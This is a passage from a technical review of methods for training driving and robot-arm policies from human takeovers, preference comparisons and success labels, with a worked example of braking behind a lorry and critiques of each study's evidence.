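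At the first step π and π_ref are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is then −log σ(0) = −log ½ ≈ 0.693 for any data. Any other starting value means something is wrong with the implementation. After the first step, the absolute value of the loss has little meaning, as the following invented example shows for β = 0.1.

| | Brake at 2.5 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² | Anything else | Loss |
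|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 2% | 18% | 0.693 |
| Intended result | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.538 |
| Unwanted result | 1% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 0.555 |

In the last row, the loss has improved almost as much as in the row above, although the driver's action has become less likely. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two actions' probabilities, so the rest of the probability could go to any other action, such as swerving.

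A policy with continuous outputs can fail in another way. Suppose it outputs a normal distribution of fixed width centred on a deceleration μ. The difference between the two log-probabilities is then proportional to (μ − 2.5)² − (μ − 5)² = 5μ − 18.75, which keeps growing as μ increases. The loss would therefore keep pushing the policy to brake harder, even beyond 5 m/s². The reference policy doesn't prevent this, because it only adds a constant to the difference.

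Adding an imitation term helps with both problems, because it rewards the policy for making the driver's action likely in absolute terms. The most successful methods below include such a term in some form.

### Extending a comparison to states the car never reached

A driver who takes over early keeps the car out of the dangerous states that would have followed. That is good for safety, but it leaves the log without examples from those states. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill the gap with predictions:

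1. The policy proposes an action. A prediction model works out where the car would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating that action.
2. The person sees the predicted path as dots on a screen, and takes over for the next ten steps if it leads to trouble.
3. At a takeover, the algorithm records that a_h is better than a_r in each of the first L predicted states, although both actions come from the present state.
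4. The policy trains on these comparisons, using the DPO loss without π_ref, and also imitates the driver's actions in the states where the driver performed them.

In the lorry example, after another 0.4 seconds of weak braking the car would be travelling at 9 m/s with 11.2 metres left, and the driver's 5 m/s² would still stop it in time. After 1.2 seconds, it would need 4.9 metres to stop at that rate but have only 4.8. Braking at 5 m/s² would still be better than braking at 2.5 m/s², so the comparison holds even after the driver's correction is no longer enough to stop the car in time. Comparisons between steering actions stop holding sooner. Half a second after a driver has swerved left around a parked van, swerving further left may be worse than what the policy proposed.

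Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the person:

J(π_h) − J(π) = O( √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist )

The term ε is the preference loss left after training, relative to the human's own policy. The term δ_pref measures how wrong the copied comparisons are, and it grows with L. The term δ_dist measures the mismatch between the states in the comparisons and those the policy visits, and it shrinks as L grows. In MetaDrive, the best value was L = 4, or 0.4 seconds.

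With a real person supervising, the method reached a 76 per cent success rate after 10,000 steps and 12 minutes, with the person driving 2,900 of those steps. PVP reached 46 per cent with 4,900 human steps. Cai and colleagues then replaced the person with a trained neural network to make it practical to test the method's parts separately.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
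| With the full DPO loss | 80% |
| With a simpler prediction model | 78% |
| Random action in place of the expert's | 45% |
| Imitation only, no comparisons | 42% |
| Random action in place of the policy's | 38% |
| Imitating the expert's action in the predicted states, no comparisons | 36% |
| Comparisons only, no imitation | 4% |

These results are the best evidence that the comparison itself is useful. Replacing the policy's proposal with a random action removes the whole benefit, so the method needs the policy's specific mistake for the comparison. Imitating the expert's action in the predicted states does worse than leaving those states out, but using the same states for comparisons nearly doubles the success rate. That fits the lorry calculation, in which an outdated correction was no longer right but was still the better of the two actions. Comparisons can do very badly without imitation,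 as the 4 per cent in the last row shows.

The full DPO loss did as well as the simpler one, but its reference policy needed 10,000 steps of expert demonstrations. This is less of a drawback for a fleet, because the car maker already has a policy that could serve as the reference.

The extension to predicted states could also work on a fixed log, since it needs only the car's state, the two actions and a model of how the car moves. The difficulty is getting sensor data for the predicted states. The MetaDrive policy takes 259 numbers as input, which a program can recompute for any position. A camera-based policy would need reconstructed or rendered images from places where the car never was.

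### Two driving models trained on takeovers

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the way a fleet operates, because it works in rounds and keeps the policy fixed during each one. Its policy is also more realistic. It takes images from six cameras and chooses among 4,096 paths, while a second output selects the throttle, brake and steering. However, a rule-based program took the place of human drivers. The program had perfect information about the simulated world, and it took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount.

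In each round, the policy first imitates the program's actions, mixed with the original demonstrations, and then trains on comparisons from that round's takeovers. This second step uses a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and requires the preferred action to score higher than the other by a margin. Five rounds produced 32,974 training samples. Liu and colleagues count samples rather than takeovers, but at ten samples a second this would be about 1,650 takeovers.

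The policy was tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for infractions. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes within the time limit and without a violation.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any takeover data | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
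| Comparisons only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| Imitation, then comparisons | 65.9 | 34.9% |
| The same, over several rounds | 71.4 | 40.8% |

The total gain of about 34 successful routes is too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how much the comparisons contributed. In the fourth row, which seems to cover a single round, adding them to imitation gained about 11 routes, which could be luck. Repeating the process helped at least as much. The improvement stopped after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which, for example, can't distinguish red traffic lights from green ones.

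Unlike the other methods, TakeAD counts the action that the policy currently rates highest as the rejected one, rather than the action that the program overrode. The comparison therefore never refers to a mistake that the policy has stopped making, but nobody has rejected the new top-rated action either. If training has moved the policy from braking at 2.5 m/s² to braking at 4 m/s², which would also stop the car before the lorry, TakeAD would still mark 4 as worse than 5.

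*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem on a robot arm by keeping the original pair and giving it more weight when a critic rates the person's action above the policy's current one. On the two harder of its three tasks, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag, the method succeeded 70 and 68 per cent of the time, compared with 32 and 34 per cent for a modified version of PVP and 6 and 4 per cent for HACO. But the weighting needs a reliable critic, and OHP-RL trained its critic online with a reward for completing the task.

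Mo and colleagues also tested deliberately crude corrections. In one version of the sandbag task, operators moved the arm away from danger but not towards the goal. The success rate of a rival method that partly imitates corrections fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while their own method's rate fell from 68 to 52. This supports the idea that learning from comparisons requires less of the person giving corrections than imitation does. This matters for cars because an emergency manoeuvre is often better than the policy's plan without being a good example to copy.

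*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does use human drivers. It starts with a vision-language-action model that answers questions about a traffic scene and then decides how to drive. The model drives in a simulator until it crashes or gets stuck. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset then goes through a replay of the scenario and takes over when it becomes dangerous. DPO trains the model to prefer the person's behaviour to its own.

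One of their cases closely resembles the lorry example. The car in front changes lane and reveals a broken-down vehicle. Before the training, the model kept its speed and braked too late. Afterwards it changed lane early and avoided the collision.

On Dev10, the subset of Bench2Drive that Fang and colleagues used, the driving score rose from 53.3 to 72.2 and the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent. The subset's name and the round percentages suggest that it has ten routes, in which case the model succeeded on three more routes than before. Most of the other models in their comparison were tested on a different set of routes, so the claim to have beaten them is weak. The main text also doesn't give the number of takeovers, so the result doesn't show how many corrections such a model needs.

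| Method | Who took over | Takeover data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | A person at a screen | 2,900 steps, or about 290 one-second takeovers | MetaDrive | Success of 76%, against 46% for PVP |
| TakeAD | A rule-based program | 32,974 samples in five rounds | Bench2Drive, 220 routes | Success from 25% to 41% |
| CoReVLA | People in virtual reality | No count in the main text | Bench2Drive, Dev10 subset | Success from 20% to 50% |

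All three tests took place in simulation. None shows what comparisons would add to a policy trained on takeovers from real roads.

### The plan that nobody carried out

Every method so far assumes that the replaced action was worse, but the car never carried it out. A driver who takes over to reach a different exit rejects a good plan. A nervous driver may brake a moment before the car would have. In both cases the log contains a pair that looks like the one in the lorry example, and training on it teaches the policy to avoid good driving.

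Long takeovers make this worse. In the lorry log the driver stays in control for 100 steps, but only the first marks a decision to reject what the car was doing. For the other 99, the driver never sees the policy's proposals. They may well match the driver's own actions in steering round the lorry, yet PVP would label every one −1. If the two actions are identical, the labels +1 and −1 cancel out and the critic learns a value of 0. If they differ slightly, say 5.0 and 4.9 m/s², the critic has to learn values as far apart as +1 and −1 for almost identical actions. A simple precaution would be to drop pairs whose two actions are nearly the same.

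Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, label each recorded action "desirable" or "undesirable" instead of comparing pairs of actions. They argue that meaningful pairs are hard to obtain because a robot can't return to the same state to try a second action. Their method, Action Preference Optimization, counts demonstrations, corrections and the robot's undisturbed actions as desirable, and the ten steps before a takeover as undesirable.

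The method starts from the same log-ratio as DPO, r = log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)), and maximises the average of

- λ_D σ(r − z) for desirable actions
- λ_U σ(z − r) for undesirable actions

The baseline z is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference, a measure of how much the policy has changed overall. A desirable action scores well if its probability has risen by more than z, and an undesirable action scores well if it has not.

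The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for a problem in models that produce actions as *tokens*, the discrete units in which language models write. These models treat two neighbouring tokens as entirely different, even though they may stand for almost the same movement. Xia and colleagues therefore base the weights on the actual distance between the recorded action and the policy's current one. Desirable actions get more weight the further the policy is from them, and undesirable actions the closer it is, so training concentrates on good actions the policy hasn't learned yet and mistakes it still makes.

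On four simulated robot-arm tasks, with 50 recordings each, the average success rate rose from 40.5 to 48 per cent. The same approach without these weights reached 43.5 per cent, and Sirius reached 39.5 per cent. On a real arm that had to fit a square block over a peg, 20 recordings raised success from 65 to 85 per cent. With the peg in a new position, success rose from 25 to 55 per cent, while ordinary imitation of the same data lowered it to 10 per cent. Each real-arm figure comes from only 20 trials.

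DPO scored 37 per cent in the simulated comparison, below the untrained starting point. That result is weak evidence about takeover pairs, because Xia and colleagues generated the rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's own actions. Experiments by Cai and colleagues showed that comparisons stop working when the rejected action isn't the real mistake. A fair test would use the policy's proposals that people actually overrode as the rejected actions. Ren and colleagues' comparison of paired and unpaired preferences on fleet data belongs with the discussion of the pre-takeover window.

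Unpaired labels have an advantage with a fixed log because they apply to actions the car carried out, and the log shows that a takeover followed. The labels don't show whether the takeover was justified.

The objection to pairs is much weaker when physics is enough to show which action was worse. The weak braking would have taken the car into the lorry two seconds later, so we know it was worse than stopping without having to try it. The evidence for the pairs is even stronger in CoReVLA, which replays only scenarios in which the model has already failed.

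A car maker could check each pair of actions before using it as a comparison. A program would simulate both actions from the moment of the takeover and keep the pair only if the policy's action leads to a collision or takes the car off the road and the driver's does not. This would exclude most takeovers made for comfort or a change of route. Pairs that fail the check could still serve as ordinary corrections or go to a person for review.

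Cai and colleagues' results give some support for such a check. Their simpler prediction model moves only the car and assumes that everything else stands still, yet using it lowered performance by only 3 percentage points. Their method also still outperformed the methods it was compared with in MetaDrive when they added random errors of up to 25 per cent to the predictions. But they predicted only one second ahead, which would miss the collision with the lorry because it is two seconds away at the moment of the takeover.

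Looking further ahead requires a better model of other traffic. If a car follows another at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, a program that treats the leading car as stationary will predict a crash in 1.3 seconds, so with a two-second horizon it would flag ordinary driving as a failure. The check is therefore most reliable for stationary obstacles and road edges. For a pedestrian who might stop or a driver who might give way, it is only as reliable as the prediction of what they would have done.

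## How do corrections combine with labels of success and failure?

A takeover gives information mainly about the moments around it. A supervisor can also judge a recording afterwards, by marking each episode (one attempt at a task) as a success or a failure, or by scoring parts of it. These labels take little effort, and the person doesn't need to know what the right action would have been. They also cover the long stretches in which nobody intervened. But it is hard to work out from one label how much each of hundreds of actions contributed to the result, and harder still when a person performed some of them. The evidence comes from robot arms and hands, except for one small study of simulated driving.

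### Scoring parts of a recording

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, asked people to draw a curve over the video of a robot's attempt, showing how close the robot was to finishing its task. With this method, called *reward sketching*, one person can score hundreds of frames a minute. People mostly agreed on which of two frames in an episode was better but used different scales, so Cabi and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on the order of the frames. If one frame's sketched value is more than 0.2 above another's, the model has to score it at least 0.1 higher, and the loss grows with any shortfall. A second loss term pushes the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and those of all other frames below 0.7.

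The trained model can then score every recording in the archive, including those made for other tasks. One of the datasets held 193 hours of recordings in which human operators, scripts or earlier policies controlled a robot arm handling coloured objects. An offline actor-critic algorithm (*batch* reinforcement learning is an older name for offline reinforcement learning) learned from these scores to stack objects, lift cloth and insert a USB plug. Some of the policies it learned did better than the human operators.

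Early reward models also gave high scores to behaviour that nobody wanted, and the policies exploited this. The error resembles the critic's overestimate for swerving in the earlier example. Cabi and colleagues corrected it by running the policy, sketching the bad episodes and retraining, usually two or three times per task. With a car, these errors would appear in traffic. Cabi and colleagues also warn that sketching is hard for tasks where variable speed is important, and driving is one of them. For example, a car that stops behind a lorry is driving well, even though it makes no progress.

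Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, applied scores to driving. A person drove a simulated car for an hour, 20 minutes of it well, 20 minutes swerving and 20 minutes drifting to one side of the road and back. The bad driving supplied states that good driving never reaches, and no policy had to explore them. For those parts, a "backseat driver" turned a steering wheel to show which way the car should have steered, and roughly how much more. A rule converted this into a score f between −1 and 1, and the policy minimised

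f (θ − θ̂)²

where θ is the recorded steering angle and θ̂ is the policy's. A positive score pulls the policy towards the recorded angle and a negative score pushes it away.

The push has no built-in limit. Suppose the same loss is used for braking, and the data for one state contain weak braking at 2.5 m/s² with a score of −0.5 and firm braking at 5 m/s² with a score of 1. The loss is lowest at 7.5 m/s², which is harder than any braking in the data. With scores of −1 and 1, the loss would keep falling as braking got harder. The scoring rule also gives a positive score whenever the car steers in the right direction but not far enough, so a version for braking would wrongly mark the weak braking in the lorry example as worth copying.

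The negative examples still helped. Averaged over three training runs, the car lasted more than 1.5 times as long before crashing or leaving the road as it did when trained only to clone the good examples. But the policies were weak, and one of the better versions during tuning lasted only about 30 seconds.

### How RECAP labels every action

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, combine corrections with outcome labels on a much larger scale. Their method, RECAP, trains a vision-language-action model built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence:

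1. Pre-train a value model and a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task.
3. Run the policy. In some episodes it works alone, and in others an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes. People mark every episode as a success or a failure.
4. Retrain the value model on all the data for the task.
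5. Use the value model to label each of the robot's actions "positive" or "negative", and label all human corrections "positive".
6. Retrain the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra input, and repeat from step 3.

Steps 4 and 6 start from the pre-trained networks in every round, which Amin and colleagues found helped avoid drift. The policy stays fixed while the robot collects data, so the loop is offline, as it is for a fleet.

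The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful episode and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. From any point in a successful episode, the return is minus the number of steps left. The value model V learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It trains on observed returns and never takes a maximum over untried actions, so it avoids the main source of extrapolation error. However, it estimates how well the people and policies in the data would do from a given state, which may be far below the best possible.

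The advantage compares the prediction before and after a short stretch of N steps:

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), with n = N

Here o is the robot's observation, and N is 50 steps, or one second. (In pre-training, the stretch runs to the end of the episode, which gives a noisier estimate but takes less compute.) Suppose the model predicts 500 more steps. If it predicts 400 one second later, the advantage is −50 − 400 + 500 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt it is folding and the model now predicts 520, the advantage is −70.

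An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own data in each round is positive. For one task where the policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10 per cent.

The policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" with its other inputs and learns to reproduce the recorded action. During training, the label is missing 30 per cent of the time, so the network also learns to act without one. When the robot works alone, the input is always "positive". The policy has learned from all the data, good and bad, but produces the kind of action that went with good results. Formally, it approximates

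π̂(a|o) ∝ π_ref(a|o) · ( π_ref(a|positive, o) / π_ref(a|o) )^β

where π_ref is the mixture of behaviour in the data. With β = 1, the usual setting, the right-hand side is simply π_ref(a|positive, o).

How often the policy takes a rare action depends heavily on the threshold. In the earlier state with 98 cases of "keep speed" and two of "brake", if both braking cases and a fraction p of the others are labelled positive, the policy brakes with probability 2/(2 + 98p). This is 5 per cent when p = 0.4 and 100 per cent when p = 0. The threshold applies to a whole task, so nobody chooses p for a particular state. Raising β to 2.5, the top of the range that Amin and colleagues suggest, increases the 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, but they warn that higher settings can make movements too aggressive.

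RECAP labels every correction "positive", which bypasses the value model. The 2025 version of the paper calls this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. Amin and colleagues' 2026 conference version cautions that operators can't guarantee the best action, that taking over can itself disrupt the task, and that a more general treatment remains to be found. Like plain imitation, RECAP therefore treats a person's actions as good even when they aren't, and it uses values only for the robot's own actions.

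### What RECAP achieved

The robot had two arms and performed household and factory tasks. The table shows the data Amin and colleagues collected on the robot after the initial demonstrations and compares the final policy with the one trained only on demonstrations. *Throughput* is the number of successful attempts per hour.

| Task | Autonomous episodes | Episodes with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
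| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput fell in the first round and doubled in the second |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |

The robot's final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry, and it made espresso for 13 hours without a break. These are strong results for one or two rounds of retraining, about as many as a car maker might manage in half a year. Each round took about 200 GPU-hours on average, so compute would not be an obstacle.

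The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for outcome labels, because that policy improved without any corrections. The robot had become nearly as fast as its trainers, so they struggled to correct it. This fits the limit on imitation described earlier. Once a policy performs about as well as its supervisors, they may no longer be able to show it anything better, but they can still judge whether it succeeded.

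The contribution of the corrections is harder to isolate because no experiment leaves out only the corrections. The conference version does add a test on T-shirts and shorts without the autonomous episodes, and the policy does worse when trained this way. Amin and colleagues write that using both kinds of data generally gives the best results, and that their relative value depends on the task. A final experiment removed one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and the policy reached 97 per cent success. Amin and colleagues attribute this to autonomous data alone in both versions, but the 2025 appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is poor evidence that a policy can unlearn a mistake without corrections.

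On the T-shirt data, RECAP also did far better than advantage-weighted regression, which had a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the weighting, which in effect discards much of the data. That seems plausible, though they tested it on one task and with one value model.

### Who earned the success?

Value models are meant to find mistakes whose effects appear later. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, describes a robot that picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and later can't insert it. A good value model's prediction should drop at the grasp, where the robot made the mistake.

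A rescue can hide that drop, because the mistake then gets credit for the success that follows. In the lorry example, suppose weak braking would always end in a collision without intervention, but drivers prevent 99 out of 100 collisions. The labels then give weak braking a success rate of 99 per cent, when its rate without intervention is zero.

The data must first record who was in control. *Physical AI* recommends storing the autonomous, human and resumed stretches separately, and notes that a successful last stretch doesn't make the whole episode autonomous. It also distinguishes takeovers that only move the robot out of danger from those that show how to complete the task. Similarly, a driver who steers round a lorry shows how to continue the journey, which braking to a halt does not. *Training in Deployment* (2026) labels each short run of actions as human or robot, and leaves mixed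 runs unlabelled. This prevents a rescued episode from being treated as one long expert demonstration, but it doesn't identify which actions caused the success.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, use the change of control to assign the outcome. Their method, HABC, follows three rules:

- If nobody took over, the whole episode gets the success or failure label.
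- If somebody did, only the robot's stretch after the last takeover gets it.
- Human stretches never get it. The policy imitates them instead.

Only the last 20 seconds of the stored minute around the lorry would count as a success. The weak braking would get no label, which is better than labeling it incorrectly.

HABC then estimates two quantities. The first is the probability p that the robot will succeed from its current state, which it learns from labelled successes and failures. The second is the number of steps still needed, which it learns from successes only, including successful human stretches. Each gives an advantage for every step. A_v is the change in the log-odds of success, and A_e is positive if the robot gets ahead of schedule and negative if it falls behind. The weight of a successful robot action in the cloning loss is

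g = 1 + tanh( (1 − p) A_v + p A_e )

before rescaling. If an action raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 and is on schedule, its weight is 1.7. If p is steady at 0.95 and the action achieves nothing, its weight is 0.26. The policy therefore concentrates on rescuing doubtful situations first and on speed once success is likely. Actions from failed episodes get zero weight, and human corrections at first get a weight of 1.

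Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks in which a two-armed robot handles soft objects. For each task, they started with 200 demonstrations and added 100 robot episodes per round. The table shows success rates over 50 trials.

| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, first three rounds | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| HABC, best version after further rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

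The gains on the first two tasks are too large to be due to chance. The improvement from 12 to 22 per cent is only five more successes and could easily be luck. Choosing the best version also raises the results in the bottom row.

The argument for the credit rule is sound, but the experiments don't show how much the rule helps in practice, because no test changes it alone. The closest comparison is with a method that lacks the rule, but that method also discards actions below a threshold, whereas HABC only reduces their weight. The threshold comes from RECAP, but the comparison method doesn't use RECAP's labelled input, so its lower scores don't show that HABC is better than RECAP.

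For cars, the rule would waste a lot of data. If a driver takes over in the last minute of an hour's drive, the first 59 minutes would lose their label, although most of that driving was fine. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) divides the robot's part of a rescued episode into a normal and a suboptimal stretch, and tries to withhold undeserved credit only from the suboptimal one. But this requires a model that can detect where the mistake began.

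A more serious problem is that HABC needs examples of failure. In each round, the operators rescued about half of the failing episodes and let the rest fail. Drivers can't let a car crash. If they prevent every collision, all the labelled stretches are successes, and the estimated probability of success approaches 1 everywhere, including in front of the lorry. One could count each takeover as a failure of the stretch before it, but this would treat a takeover to change route the same as one to avert a crash, as the takeover penalty does.

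### Learning on the robot after an offline start

RECAP and HABC retrain a large network in every round. Two other methods from 2026 freeze the large network after offline training and then learn, on the robot, a small adjustment to the network's actions.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *BORA*, start with a policy and a critic trained offline on 60 to 100 recordings per task. The robots have human-like hands, which are hard to control and to correct. A small second network then learns to modify the frozen policy's output:

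a_final = a_base + λ a_adjustment

Training penalises an adjustment if the critic doesn't rate the result above the original action by a set margin. It also imitates recorded actions and keeps the adjustments small. The critic keeps learning from batches drawn half from the old data and half from the new. On five of the six tasks, the reward depends on success, with penalties for time and for each takeover, and a bonus for recovery. If the bonus were larger than the takeover penalty, the robot could earn more reward by needing rescue.

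Two rounds of ten episodes per task raised the total from 73 to 99 successes in 120 trials. On objects absent from all training, success on five tasks rose from 52 to 70 per cent. Both improvements took only 20 new episodes per task, which is encouraging for learning from rare corrections, but Chen and colleagues note that the gains combine the effects of the new data and the new training method. On three tasks, they also compared BORA with a method that retrains the full network by imitation on an equal number of new episodes. BORA succeeded in 49 of 60 trials and the other method in 38. Part of BORA's advantage may come from better corrections, because on one of those tasks, twisting a bottle cap, its operators had software to help with the finger movements. They completed all 20 attempted corrections with the software and 6 of 20 without it.

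Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, ask how closely the policy should follow a correction. They start from the observation that people are consistent in some parts of a movement and variable in others. BEE trains a *correction model* on pairs of the frozen policy's proposal and the person's action. For each dimension i of the action, it predicts the corrected value âᵢ and the spread σᵢ of human corrections around it. The small network then looks for the action with the highest critic value, staying close to the frozen policy's proposal, subject to a limit on

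ρ = (1/D) Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where D is the number of dimensions. Suppose drivers facing the lorry brake at 5 m/s² on average, with a spread of 1.5, but all keep the wheel straight to within half a degree. With these two dimensions, braking at 3.5 m/s² adds 0.5 to ρ, while steering one degree off adds 2. The critic would be fairly free to choose gentler braking but not to swerve.

| Method | Phone charging | Snack hanging | Cloth aligning | Bowl placing (simulated) |
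|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 90% | 0% | 37% | 28% |
| Earlier method that stores the correction in place of the proposal | 58% | 22% | 73% | 77% |
| BEE | 100% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

Each method started with about 20 episodes of corrections and then got 70 more episodes per task, or 25 in simulation. For phone charging and cloth aligning, the figures cover only the final, delicate phase. On snack hanging, which the frozen policy never managed, BEE did much worse when Zhao and colleagues used one overall limit instead of a spread for each dimension, trained the policy directly on the raw corrections, or hid the proposal from the correction model. These results are another reason for a car to log its own plan alongside the driver's action.

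A small spread shows that people agree, but they may agree on a bad action. If most drivers brake late, BEE would keep the car close to late braking. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse, and on the road they are sparse nearly everywhere. People controlled between 12 and 65 per cent of the steps while BEE was learning, compared with 0.3 per cent for a driver who takes over once an hour.

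Freezing the main policy could suit a car maker, because a small, limited adjustment is less likely to spoil ordinary driving. Learning continuously on the road, as BEE would, is less suitable, because BEE updates its network while the robot works and adds random noise to the robot's actions to try alternatives. BORA's two rounds are much closer to what a fleet could do.

### What changes on the road

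Robots in these experiments can repeat a task hundreds of times from a similar starting point. To remove the collar mistake, Amin and colleagues laid the shirt out in the same awkward way for every attempt. A value model can then be trained on the results of different actions in nearly the same state. A car maker can't recreate the lorry scene on the road, so it has to find similar scenes across its fleet, and these may not be similar enough. A drive also has no natural end point, so its label depends on where the episode is cut. Ending the lorry episode a minute after the takeover, instead of at the takeover, changes its label from failure to success.

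Failures on the road are also so rare that outcome labels carry little information. If half of all attempts fail, each label provides one bit. If one in 1,000 fails, each label provides 0.011 bits on average, so a car maker would need about 90 times as many labels to get the same information. The methods above did most of their learning where failures were much more common, with starting success rates mostly between 10 and 90 per cent.

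RECAP's reward subtracts the same amount for every second a task takes, which is sensible for folding shirts. In a car, it would trade time saved against the risk to other road users. At ten steps a second, with a failure penalty equal to 10,000 steps, saving ten seconds would justify adding 1 percentage point to the risk of a collision. The penalty would have to be far larger, and the value model would then have to estimate tiny probabilities of failure from logs in which drivers had prevented almost all the failures.

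## What should the car learn from the seconds before a takeover?

In the lorry log, the car starts braking too gently two seconds before the driver takes over. The only firm braking comes later, when less room is left, so a policy that copies that braking may still start too gently.

Starting to brake earlier lets the car brake much more gently. At a steady 15 m/s, a car needs 22.5 metres to stop at 5 m/s². Starting 1.5 seconds earlier gives it another 22.5 metres, so it can brake at 2.5 m/s². The car in the example gains less because it is already slowing down. To stop 5 metres short of the lorry, it has to brake at 5.0 m/s² if it starts at the takeover, 3.7 m/s² if it starts one second earlier, or 3.2 m/s² if it starts two seconds earlier.

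A policy that plans several seconds ahead can learn to plan a late, hard stop if its training target is the recorded path. Two seconds before the takeover, the path for the next six seconds consists of two seconds of weak braking followed by the driver's hard braking. Sirius avoids this problem by ignoring the frames just before a takeover, while several other methods give these frames a new target.

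### How late drivers are

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. They measured danger by *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

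This means that many recorded corrections begin while the situation is still getting worse. It doesn't prove that the drivers were late, because the time to collision can keep falling even after a prompt response. In the lorry example, it is 1.5 seconds at the takeover and falls to 1.4 about 0.6 seconds later, although the driver immediately brakes at 5 m/s².

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of delay from a simulator experiment. Its 48 participants drove through a town, sometimes steering themselves and sometimes supervising a car that steered itself. Pedestrians stepped into the road and an oncoming car turned across the participants' path. People noticed these hazards about equally early in both conditions, but they reacted between 0.6 and 1.05 seconds later when supervising. At 15 m/s, a car travels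 roughly 10 to 16 metres in that time. The participants knew that the automation would not respond to any hazard, so drivers who trust their car may well be even slower.

The log at least records quite accurately when the driver acted. Wang and Zhou found that drivers often touched the brake or the wheel before the assistance switched off, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested whether delay makes corrections less useful for training. They used HG-DAgger to train policies for controlling a simulated humanoid on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the expert stepped in. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. The expert was a trained policy, so the drop doesn't come from people correcting less skilfully when they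 step in late.

Delay also harms methods that learn only from the timing of interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) added a fixed delay to simulated interventions in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, and RLIF performed worse. Their own method, which also keeps the policy close to its starting point, still performed well. Keeping the policy close seems a sensible precaution when the penalty may fall on the wrong time steps.

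### Moving the correction back in time

*Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to deal with reaction delay. In their model, the expert responds at each step to the state a few steps earlier, and the length of the delay is unknown. Their *backtracking* method rewrites the actions in a fixed window before each takeover by interpolating between the action at the start of the window and the expert's correction.

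If the window covers the two seconds of weak braking, the new labels rise evenly from 2.5 to 5 m/s². A car that followed these labels and then braked at 5 m/s², as the driver did, would stop 11 metres short of the lorry instead of 5 metres.

Bi and colleagues also trained a network to predict a *sub-goal*, a compressed description of what the car should see 1.25 seconds later. They reasoned that a late correction often brings the car to the right place, even if the route there was poor. In the CARLA driving simulator, the car traveled furthest without an intervention when they used both backtracking and sub-goals.

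They acknowledge that their target is a heuristic. It assumes that the right early action lies between what the car did and what the driver did later, and it uses the same window for every takeover. That assumption fits braking for a stationary lorry fairly well, but it is less suitable for steering, where a partial swerve may be worse than not swerving at all.

### Choosing an earlier plan from fleet logs

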